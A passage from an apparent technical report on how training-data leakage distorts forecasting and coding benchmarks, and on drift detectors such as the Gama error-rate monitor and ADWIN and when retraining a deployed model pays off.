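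A date filter alone doesn't keep later information out of the training data. If a developer selects pages by creation date, a page written in 2019 and edited in 2023 will pass a 2021 cutoff with the later edits included. A pretrained model used as a starting point may have learned from text written after the cutoff, and labels may come from a later revision of the categories. The safest course is to filter by the latest date on which anything in the example could have changed, start from a model with an earlier cutoff, and delete near-copies of the test pages from every candidate model's training data.

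Even a little leakage can distort a test, as Zhang and Stadie show with a simple model of forecasting. Suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times as large, and the Brier score squares it, so

share of the error that leakage removes = 1 − (1 − w)²

If leakage moves a forecast halfway to the actual outcome, the Brier score falls by 75%, and if it moves the forecast 30% of the way, the score falls by 51%. For an event that happened, a 40% forecast made without leakage has a Brier score of 0.36, which falls to 0.09 if leakage moves the forecast to 70%. If the forecast without leakage was 90%, moving it halfway lowers the score only from 0.01 to 0.0025, so leakage improves scores most on the questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

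The experiment with two copies of one model, described earlier, showed this pattern. Among questions with 64 leaked documents each, the copy that had read the outcomes gained 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula overestimated the gain on the hardest fifth, where the model made less use of what it had read.

Since scores alone can't reveal leakage, Zhang and Stadie recommend using one of two outside references. One is a known training cutoff, where an abrupt fall in the model's advantage suggests leakage. The other is a comparison model that certainly never saw the answers and whose knowledge fades at a similar rate. A comparison model that is too weak gives false alarms. Using the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison instead of the better-matched GPT-5 raised one leakage estimate to 0.055, while the estimate with GPT-5 was not significant.

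There were clear signs of leakage on LiveCodeBench. The advantage of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over later models fell by 9.0 and 9.5 points at their own cutoffs, with no significant fall at the other dates tested. On forecasting questions, none of four newer models showed a significant drop at its own cutoff when compared with models from other developers. One of the four, GPT-5.5, showed a drop of 0.078 when compared with archived forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time, but that estimate has only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff. The smallest effect the other tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, so some could have missed a drop as large as 0.078.

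### How a drift detector works

Forward validation takes several training runs, so teams with a model already in use often want a way to tell that its training data are out of date that takes less computation. A drift detector is a program that monitors a stream of results or inputs and raises an alarm when they change by more than chance would explain.

*Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, introduced the best-known error-rate monitor. After *i* predictions, the monitor computes the error rate so far, *p*, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. When p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, it issues a warning and starts saving new examples. At p_min + 3·s_min it signals drift, and the model's operators train a new one on the examples saved since the warning. If the error rate falls again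 before that point, the warning counts as a false alarm.

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time for 1,000 predictions and then 30% of the time. On average, the warning comes about 50 predictions after the change and the alarm about 105 after it. That leaves roughly 55 examples for training the new model, enough for a very simple rule but not much else.

The error rate in this method is an average over the whole history, so a long good record hides a recent problem. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids this by keeping a window of recent results and trying many ways of cutting it into an older part and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

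√( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) )

it drops the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the parts, n is their sum, and δ sets how often false alarms may occur. The table shows roughly how many predictions each method needs after the jump from 10% to 30%, with δ = 0.05.

| Predictions before the jump | Error-rate monitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 105 | 170 |
| 10,000 | 310 | 170 |

Gama and colleagues also tested their monitor on Australian electricity prices from 1996 to 1998, where the task was to predict whether the price would be above or below its recent average. For the final week, a decision tree trained on the most recent data, about ten weeks selected by the monitor, had an error of 19.9%, compared with 23.5% for one trained on all the data and 24.7% for one trained on the last year. For the final day, the error was 10.4% with the monitor and 12.5% with the last year of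 data, a difference of only one prediction because a day has 48 half-hour periods.

Both methods need the right answers soon after each prediction. When they arrive late, teams often compare the distributions of old and new inputs instead, which can reveal covariate shift but not a change in the right answer for a given input.

### Why an alarm is not yet a reason to retrain

A change in the inputs may do no harm. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) points out that retraining after such a change only adds cost, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) likewise distinguishes reacting to any change in the inputs from reacting when the model performs worse. A higher error rate doesn't prove that retraining will help either. In the spam example at the start of this report, the error doubled because more of the mail was on a difficult topic, and the old filter was still the best one possible.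 The change may also be temporary, or so recent that there is too little new data to learn from.

Drift detectors have had mixed results. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that one detector never raised an alarm on records from Alibaba's computers, so the model was never retrained. On Google's records, two others raised alarms so often that retraining used more energy than it would have on a fixed schedule, and with one of them AUC sometimes fell by 1%. On malware, by contrast, *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) reports that retraining only after alarms did about as well as retraining every period. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) advises against retraining network traffic classifiers on a fixed schedule because most of the retraining would be unnecessary, though it finds that current models lose much of their precision within a week or two.

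Retraining also takes time, and *When to Retrain* (2026) notes that the old model keeps making predictions until the new one is ready. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a day, each mistake costs $1, and retraining would cut the error rate from 12% to 10%. The new model would save $200 a day, so it would take 15 days to recover a retraining cost of $3,000. If the new model needs five days to go into service, the drift has to last at least 20 days for retraining to break even. The 2-point gain is the uncertain figure here, and it can be estimated with a forward test on the newest labeled examples.

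Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model to predict defaults, using the loans from before 2010, and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. Retraining cost 5 units and recalibration cost 1. Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed default rates without changing the ranking of borrowers. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and observed rates.

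| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Act only on drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

The last policy retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years, and got about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining for about a quarter of the cost. Those three actions add up to 7 units at the stated prices, so the total of 12 probably includes the first training run. The policy's AUC and calibration error also varied least from year to year, but the confidence interval for this variation partly overlaps those of the first two policies and almost completely overlaps that of yearly retraining.

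The rule depends first on how far the inputs have shifted. If they have shifted little, it calls for no change, however bad the predictions are, so it would miss a change in who defaults that occurs without a shift in the inputs. If they have shifted moderately, it calls for recalibration when calibration is poor. If they have shifted a lot, it calls for retraining even when the model is still doing well.

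The comparison has other weaknesses. Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 settings of the drift thresholds on the same nine years they reported results on, which gave the chosen setting an advantage it wouldn't have had in 2010. They also treated each year's defaults as known at the end of that year. Many defaults take years to appear, so this assumption favours yearly retraining most, because it relies on the newest labels. The model that was never updated had learned only from the lender's first two and a half years, so part of its deficit may come from having too few examples rather than old ones. A fairer test would choose the thresholds on the early years, apply them unchanged to the later ones, and give every policy only the defaults that a lender could have known about at the time.
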